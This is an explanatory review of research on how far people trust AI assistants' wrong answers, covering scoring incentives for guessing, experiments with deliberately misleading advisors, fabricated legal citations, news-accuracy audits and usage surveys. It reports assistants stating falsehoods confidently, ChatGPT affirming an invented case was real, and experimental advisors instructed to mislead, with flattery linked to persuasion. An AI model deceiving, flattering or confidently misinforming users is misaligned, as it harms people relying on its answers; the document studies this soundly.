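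A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. The second stage of training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit.

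They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, and zero if it declines. The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

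Human judgement adds to the pressure because developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) says raters also prefer answers that agree with them.

The proof about pretraining is sound within its assumptions. Kalai and colleagues use an argument about incentives to explain why models still guess after the second stage, but they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. If they are right, models should decline to answer more often once developers start to reward them for doing so.

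### How often current models decline

Some models now decline to answer some questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The table compares two leading models. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the figures, and the others are calculated from them, assuming that each wrong answer cancels one right answer.

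| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all failures | 11% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate of all, at 4%.

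This is fast progress. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

So some language models can now fail visibly. On questions of this kind, most of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures are visible, while most of Claude Fable 5.1's are silent. New models do not always decline more often than the ones they follow. The AI company Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The benchmark covers only factual recall, and a model that declines to name an obscure court case may still make a confident mistake in a calculation.

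In the main experiments below, researchers told the assistant which answer to give, so it could not decline. These experiments show how people respond to silent errors, but not how often people encounter them.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

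In the first of three experiments, 121 people in a university laboratory worked on puzzles alone. Another 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give, at random, the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% overstates the harm, because many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. The assistant's wrong answer was the one that most tempts people, and those who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

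Comparing how many puzzles people solved with and without the assistant is more informative. The table includes the third experiment, which had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

| Puzzles solved | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | With assistant, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
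| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 51% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

Wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles people solved by 12 to 19 percentage points, and right advice raised it by 17 to 26. These figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who asked was larger. In the second experiment, people who had no time limit and consulted the assistant at least twice solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

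The last column shows that people without a bonus did slightly better with the assistant than alone, which is surprising because it was wrong about half the time. Copying every answer would have given them a score of about 50%, also slightly better than they managed alone. They could not have known this, but it matters when judging whether their behaviour was foolish.

Their confidence was less justified. In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Confidence among those with the assistant did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

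*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar result for an assistant called Theta. People answered 67% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were slightly more confident, spent less time on the question (63 seconds compared with 71), and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. This may be because Theta's mistakes matched what people already believed, which would have given them little reason to look further. But people did not simply copy Theta, since they also got a third of the questions wrong when it was right.

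### Five conversations with the same assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people's reliance changes as they get to know an assistant, which a single session of puzzles does not show. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each had two possible answers, and people got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers.

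The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. The advisor was right in all, half, or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, students adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if its earlier answers had all been right, 80% if only some had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong.

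The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students received no feedback. They adopted the fifth answer 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so four wrong answers in a row had made no difference to whether they adopted the next one. Yet they had noticed some difference between the advisors, because they rated the one that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the others.

In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The third experiment made persuasion much harder. For each of 420 students, the researchers chose the correctly answered question in which the student had the most confidence (95% on average) and had the advisor argue for the wrong answer. About half the students got a one-line hint from the assistant instead of a conversation. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

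| | Conversation, advisor right so far | Conversation, advisor wrong so far | Hint, right so far | Hint, wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from the bad advisor, but it seems to have made them more likely to be misled by the good one. Students who had learned that the advisor was right four times gave up a correct answer in two cases out of three, compared with about two in five among students who had the same four conversations without feedback. Feedback gave students a better idea of how reliable the advisor had been, but it did not help them recognise the one answer that was wrong.

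This comes close to answering whether people check a system less as it becomes more accurate, a question the studies of generated SQL left open. The same kind of error was far more convincing from an advisor with a proven record. But that record consisted of four questions in a short session, and months of ordinary use could have a different effect.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. It involved 263 decisions by people recruited online, who all received feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right and 55% when its record was mixed. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

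GPT-5 was wrong on the fifth question for about half of these people. If 90% of the whole group adopted its answer, then roughly 80% of those who got a wrong answer must have accepted it, even if everyone who got a right answer accepted theirs.

Jones and colleagues set up the advisors to argue for their assigned answers as effectively as they could, and explicitly allowed them to make false statements. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake has no such instructions and may withdraw its answer when a user objects, so the experiments probably overstate how often people would accept an accidental error. The results do show the risk from a model that someone has set up to mislead. People in the first experiment could not tell an accidental error from a deliberate one, and gave almost identical ratings to the possibilities that the advisor was mistaken and that it was following instructions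 to mislead them.

### Predicting the next answer

People who trust an assistant because of its record are also judging its coverage. They assume that if it could answer the last question, it can answer the next one, much as Watt's archaeologist extrapolated from one sentence to another.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a response to one question, from either a person or a language model, and asked whether the same source would answer another question correctly. When people predicted a correct answer, they were right more often about other people than about language models. Greater confidence in a prediction was also less clearly linked to better performance when the source was a language model.

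One would expect this if people judge a model as they would a person. Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add fractions, so success on the hard problem is good evidence about the easy one. The same inference can fail for a language model. The models in this study are now old, and the comparison used a narrow set of questions, so the size of the gap may have changed.

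Newer results suggest that the underlying problem remains. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they got all four variants right in only 86% of families.

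That drop suggests that failures are scattered among questions that look alike, so a correct answer to one variant is little reassurance about the next. If a model fails each question 3% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will get all four variants right 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. If all its failures fell in a few families of questions that it could not handle at all, the figure would stay at 97%. The actual result is much closer to 89%. Users could still learn one broad limit, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

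Models can also get harder questions wrong after a change that looks harmless. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage made models more likely to answer incorrectly, especially on problems they rated as easy. The responses still included an explanation, and the final answer still followed from the reasoning. A student who had seen a model solve the original problem would have had no reason to expect a mistake in the longer version, and would have found no sign of one in the form of the response.

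### Does fluent wording cause overtrust?

Shneiderman worried that ordinary language makes people expect too much of a computer. It might also make them believe the computer's wrong answers. Language models write well and people often believe them, but fluent models are usually also knowledgeable and give reasons, which could also explain the trust. To show that fluency itself causes overtrust, researchers have to change the wording of an answer without changing whether it is correct.

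Some of the evidence does not meet this condition. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were worse at spotting errors in more fluent and plausible answers. But the errors also varied with the chatbot and the type of prompt, so the more fluent answers may have contained subtler mistakes, which would be harder to spot however they were worded.

*Plausibility as Failure* cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for the finding that the style, language and length of an explanation affect users' confidence regardless of the quality of the answer. A longer explanation that makes people more confident without improving the answer widens the gap between their trust and the system's accuracy. The finding is the best support here for the claim that presentation matters, although length is not the same as fluency.

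The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also held correctness fixed, because every answer on the fifth question was wrong. Students accepted 42% of these answers after a conversation and 17% after a bare hint. The difference is large, but a conversation adds much more than polish, since the advisor could give reasons, reply to objections and invent evidence.

Results from the earlier conversations suggest that the content of the argument mattered. Among students who received no feedback, and who disagreed with the assistant at first, acceptance was as follows:

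| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 points and of wrong answers by 16. If fluency alone explained the effect, the two increases should have been about equal. People could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, and a conversation gave them arguments to judge. The researchers had not planned this test, however, and the pattern did not appear in every comparison. When people were very unsure about a question, conversations were no more persuasive for true answers than for false ones. People seem to have needed some knowledge of the subject to recognize a bad argument.

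One result does suggest that the advisors' manner mattered more than the substance of what they said. Of their methods of persuasion, flattery was the most closely associated with success. This is a correlation, and advisors may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

Brennan and Ohaeri's results are another reason for caution, since the computer's style of English did not change how intelligent people thought it was. The evidence supports only the claim that a longer or more elaborate answer can give people unwarranted confidence in it. It does not establish that fluent English alone has this effect. An experiment to test that would need to present the same wrong answer, with the same reasons, in polished and clumsy prose.

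### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a warning. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues read that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. They also committed to an answer before receiving any advice, which is one way to make people think first. Most still adopted the advisor's answer on the fifth question. Every group received the warning and answered first, so the experiment cannot rule out that either measure helped a little, but together they were clearly not enough.

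In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, a bonus and feedback raised the share of people who rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42% among those who opened the chat. The share who rejected right advice fell from about 12% to 8%, so people did not become more suspicious of all advice. The method requires telling people after each question whether they were right, and anyone who could do that in practice could give them the correct answer instead. The experiment also combined the bonus with the feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

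Feedback is more practical in training, where the questions have known answers. But if the assistant does well in training, people may trust it too much afterwards, as the students in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues appear to have done. Training would probably work better if it included some of the assistant's typical mistakes.

A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure, but it will then give fewer right answers. In the Artificial Analysis table, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and about 9 fewer right ones. This is only a rough guide to the tradeoff. The models have different knowledge, so the comparison does not show what would happen if Anthropic made Claude more cautious. The best policy depends on the user, because someone looking for ideas may accept the extra wrong answers to get the extra right ones,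 but someone looking up a dose would not.

Instead of answering outright or declining, an assistant can express uncertainty. People can use such expressions, at least when they come from other people. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice consisting of an estimate and a range. The participants learned which advisors were better without seeing the correct dates, possibly because they could tell from a wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, that the advisor did not know.

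For this to work, a language model's wording has to reflect how likely the model is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Their prose does not always express that uncertainty. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A user who has learned to rely on phrases such as "I'm not certain" would be especially likely to believe those answers. Hedging a correct answer will also lead some users to discard it or spend time confirming it.

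Users can look for inconsistencies by asking the same question again. Anyone who asked for Kalai's birthday three times would have seen three dates and known that at least two were wrong. But repeating each question takes time and cannot expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, tended to repeat their wrong answers, while reasoning models changed their answers. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Asking a close variant of the question may reveal more, because the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were so scattered.

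Links to sources could help people check answers, but neither Jones and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave tested them. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more realistic setup, with the task on one half of the screen and the assistant and a search engine on the other. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the assistant's replies, then recorded what people did and how much of the misinformation reached their final work. These records can show whether someone who missed a mistake had tried to check the answer.

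### Was the reliance reasonable?

People who accept a wrong answer may still have behaved reasonably. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an assistant's answers "cognitive surrender", but they also note that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. The people in these experiments often had good reason to defer. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people did about as well as a coin toss. For some of the conversations, they deliberately picked questions that people had answered confidently but wrongly, so even high confidence meant little. A person who knew how unreliable their own judgment was on these questions, and who expected an assistant to be right most of the time, should have changed many of their answers.

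Checking also takes time, and it catches fewer mistakes as a system improves. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and reveals 60% of mistakes (both figures are invented). Checking 100 answers then takes 200 minutes. If the system is right 70% of the time, the user catches 18 mistakes, spending about 11 minutes on each. If it is right 95% of the time, the user catches three, spending more than an hour on each. It would be sensible to check the second system only when a mistake could do real harm. A user who did this would miss most of its errors without being careless or swayed by its prose.

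Time pressure makes deferring to the assistant even more attractive. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people working alone solved 47% of the puzzles without a time limit and 33% with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Under the same limit, people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

These explanations account for much of the behaviour, but not all. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of students accepted the advisor's fifth answer after learning that its first four were wrong. They were very unsure about that question, and about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance, but a reasonable person with that evidence would have leaned towards the opposite answer. In the third experiment, which used a question students felt sure about, the figure fell to 21%.

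Lack of effort only partly explains why people followed wrong advice on the puzzles. People working alone solved 64% of the puzzles with a bonus and feedback, compared with 42% without them, so many were capable of more than they first showed. But people with the same incentives who asked the assistant for advice still followed it 58% of the time when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people were less likely to follow wrong advice if they scored higher on a short intelligence test, and more likely to follow it if they said they trusted AI more. Presumably, some people were unwilling to check the assistant's reasoning, and others checked it but could not find the mistake.

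## Incidents, audits and surveys

In the experiments, researchers knew which answers were wrong because they had chosen them. Nobody keeps a record of the wrong answers in everyday use, which has grown very quickly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Across six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, weekly use of AI rose from 18% to 34% in a year (*Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025) and has since reached 51% (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). Evidence about how far these people trust the answers comes from mistakes that somebody caught, expert audits of answers, surveys, and records of clicks.

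### Invented cases in court

In the best-known incident, lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca had asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. It supplied several, with names, courts and dates, and he included them in the brief, which a colleague signed.

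The lawyer looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He told the court he had assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered yes. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases either. When the judge demanded copies, Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had produced.

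Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The penalty was $5,000, and he faulted them partly for standing by the fake cases after the other side had questioned them.

The failed search should have exposed the error, but the lawyer invented an explanation for the missing case, much as Weizenbaum had expected ELIZA's users to do for odd replies. His other check was worthless because he asked the same program that had made the mistake.

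Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Fabricated citations are the most common type, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations as frequent. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers.

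The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, a little over halfway through the quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

The counts cannot settle whether people have become more careful. The database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from some decisions that Charlotin added at his own discretion, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. A filing has to pass through several stages to get there. Let *u* be the number of filings that people write with AI, *a* the share of drafts with no invented case, *d* the share of faulty drafts that the writer notices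 and corrects, and *c* the share of the remaining faulty filings that a court catches and the database records. The number of recorded cases is then

*u*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*c*.

These invented figures produce the same count in two very different ways:

| | Weaker model, careful writers | Better model, careless writers |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented case | 5,000 | 1,000 |
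| Faulty drafts the writer misses | 500 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Recorded cases, if courts catch 90% | 450 | 450 |

Overreliance is five times as common in the second column, but the database would look the same because it records only the product of the four quantities. The fall from 462 to 376 could come from better models, as Charlotin believes, from more careful writers, or from judges who no longer comment on fake citations. If more people are using AI to write filings, the rate per AI-written filing has fallen by a larger percentage than the total.

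Many errors may never reach the database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Hicks mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work. With so much use and error rates anywhere near these, a few hundred cases a quarter is a small number. Either lawyers correct most errors before filing, or most are too subtle for anyone to record.

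Invented court cases are unusually easy to catch, because a citation points to a public record and the opposing side has a strong motive to look it up. When a sales manager accepts a wrong total for March, no opponent will check the books for the mistake.

### A prosecutor, a police officer and a past record

Court incidents now involve public officials too. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

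If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to consult an assistant. Simon reports that 57% of people across nine countries had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the previous week. These answers appear above the ordinary links, and a hurried reader could easily mistake text written by a model for text the search engine had found.

Other incidents have little to do with trust. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. The officer asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest possible sentence and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer misused Copilot but apparently got the statement requested, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone believed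 a false answer.

This case is among at least 25 from England and Wales in 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in published judgments. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom. The totals differ because the compilers searched for different things. Measuring overtrust from either list would require reviewing each case.

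Courts occasionally look for errors that nobody has caught. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a lawyer before a federal court in Mississippi had used Grok, xAI's assistant. Charlotin records one fabricated case and three misrepresented ones. In December 2025 the court disqualified the lawyer, imposed a fine and ordered an audit of all past filings. It also identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI. Unlike ordinary incident reports, such audits could show how many errors went unnoticed.

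### Marking assistants' answers about the news

An audit uses a fixed set of questions, so it can measure how often assistants make errors, which incident reports cannot. The largest audit on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of four assistants in 14 languages. Journalists then marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing, meaning opinions that the assistant had added and attributed to the broadcaster.

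They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers:

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, so the headline figure of 45% is not the share of false answers. The four assistants were nearly level on accuracy, with rates between 18% and 22%. Gemini looks so much worse in the table because its sources were often missing or did not support the claim.

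Faulty sourcing can matter even to someone who trusts a true answer, because it leaves them without a way to check the next one. A link may also reassure people who never open it. In one Gemini answer about Elon Musk, a link for a claim credited to Radio France led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information.

Many of the factual errors were not apparent from the answers themselves. When a BBC journalist asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, some of which appeared to be invented. A few errors were evident from the answer. When a Dutch broadcaster asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died the month before.

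The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). The audit predates the models that now decline many difficult factual questions, and those models may behave differently on news.

Several features of the study probably raised the error rates. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few people would include this, and it gave the assistant an extra chance to get the sourcing wrong. The journalists were marking how assistants had treated their own organisations' work, and the broadcasters were campaigning for more control over how that work was used. Several questions were also about fast-moving events. Nearly half the answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

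The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and the BBC answers from the two rounds allow a rough comparison. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%, even though the first round had used paid versions of three of the assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the study's figures in July 2026, but the products the study tested are now well out of date. ChatGPT, for example, was running on GPT-4o.

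A later British audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more favourable. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them. It reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. The remaining errors would be hard for a user to notice. Some answers gave an old figure or policy as current. Others stated a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, which could mislead someone in Scotland about their rights.

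In a handful of cases, answers to the same question were also inconsistent over time. Full Fact could see this because it had weeks of answers to compare, which a person who asks only once does not.

Neither audit measured whether readers believed what they were told. The journalists knew the subject and were looking for faults, so their findings could not show how many ordinary readers would have accepted the 2006 vaccine trial as news.

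### How many people say they check

The largest survey on this point is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped fund it. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used AI, 66% of employees and 76% of students said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

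These percentages sound worse than they are. The students' question asked how often they had done this, and the 76% includes everyone who did not answer "never":

| How often students relied on AI output without evaluating it | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 24% |
| Rarely | 27% |
| Sometimes, often or very often | 49% |

The 76% includes any student who has even once copied a definition without checking it. About half the students used AI this way with some regularity, which is consistent with the 52% who said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for instance by verifying its output. The employee figure probably also overstates regular use, since the report counts "rarely" in its overall measure of complacent use at work.

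Two thirds of the students and more than half of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. They could report only the mistakes they had discovered, so if they answered honestly, the true shares are at least as high. Discovering a mistake also gives people some of the feedback that many of the experiments lacked, though it may come weeks later.

Employees with some AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most or all of the time (53% compared with 40%), but they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). The second difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. Perhaps trained employees check AI output when an error would be serious and skip checking otherwise, which would be sensible. The complacency measure also covers breaches of company policy, and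 trained employees may simply be better at recognizing their own breaches.

Simon's survey suggests why so many answers go unchecked. Asked for their main reasons for using AI, 64% of people chose faster and easier answers, and 56% chose the interactivity of a natural language interface. Only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Many people rely on the answers because they are convenient, so an assistant that required as much checking as an ordinary search would lose much of its appeal for them.

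### What people click

Surveys depend on memory, and most people want to appear careful. Click records avoid both problems. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches by people who had agreed to share their browsing. According to the results quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked a link in the summary itself on 1% of visits.

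| | Kind of evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who get news from chatbots and say they always or often click through to the source | Stated | About 44% |
| ChatGPT users who say they click through to links | Stated | About 25% |
| Visits with an AI summary that led to a click on an ordinary result | Observed | 8% |
| Visits with an AI summary that led to a click on a link in the summary | Observed | 1% |

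The first figure comes from a 2026 survey in 27 countries, reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Of all respondents, 9% used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, which is about four in nine of those users. Rounding alone could put the true share anywhere from 37% to 53%. The second figure comes from *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

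The 44% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of visits, so the gap between them does not measure dishonesty. Someone who sees 50 summaries a week and opens a source once a fortnight clicks on a source in 1% of them, and might truthfully say that they open sources when it matters. The groups also differ, because people who go to a chatbot for news are unusually interested in it, while the searches in Pew's sample could be about anything, including questions too trivial to check.

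Clicks are also an unreliable sign of checking. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail. These users were more likely to click to verify something than people coming from search engines or social media, but some of Pew's 1% must have clicked to read more, not to check the answer. People can also verify an answer without clicking a link on the page, by using their memory, running a second search or asking a friend.

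Google objected that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The objection is strongest against the comparison between 8% and 15%, because Pew did not assign summaries at random and they may appear more often on questions that need only a short answer. It is much weaker against the 1% figure, which does not depend on a comparison. Unless the sample was extremely unrepresentative, people seldom open the sources that a summary offers.

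Click records have the same weakness as the White Plains logs. Pew's data showed when a user left without clicking, but not whether the summary was right or the user believed it.

### Comparison with the experiments

In both experiments and everyday use, people often accept answers without checking them. Everyday use also suggests that the small bonuses offered in experiments do not fully explain this. Mata's lawyers had a client, a judge and their reputations to think about, and still cited invented cases in a court filing. But such incidents cannot show that high stakes make no difference, because nobody has counted the lawyers who looked up a citation, found it was invented and deleted it.

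Feedback reduced reliance on a bad advisor in experiments by Jones and colleagues. Lawyers have had plenty of feedback since 2023, much of it about other lawyers. The fall in new cases could mean that they learned from it, but it is also consistent with Charlotin's explanation that models have improved. The earlier confessions in the Mississippi case suggest that even firms that have been caught do not always change their habits.

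The experiments and surveys differ most clearly on people who distrust AI. Participants in the experiments adopted the assistant's answer in most cases, but 54% of people in the Melbourne survey were wary of trusting AI systems, and only 20% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted news from chatbots. However, the experiments' participants usually had no other source, while a wary person outside the laboratory can avoid the assistant altogether.

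Reported attitudes also depend heavily on the survey's topic. The EBU and BBC cite 2025 research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In a 2026 survey about news, only 6% of people in Britain said they trusted answers from chatbots, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Trust can hardly have fallen that far in a year, and it is more likely that people think of news differently from summaries in general.

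Some of the distrust looks excessive. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Even in the EBU and BBC audit, which used demanding questions and older models, four in five answers had no significant accuracy problem. If non-users think that most answers are wrong, they are too pessimistic. Lee and See pointed out that such distrust can outlast its cause. But "I don't trust it" can also mean that one wrong answer in five is too many, or that a person cannot tell which answer is wrong. Both are reasonable views of the 2025 assistants.

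Differences in trust between countries are harder to explain by accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Both groups largely use the same few products. If they ask similar questions and the products work about equally well for them, at least one group must be misjudging how reliable the answers are. The products may work less well in the languages with the least training text, many of which are spoken in emerging economies. That would make the higher trust there more worrying.
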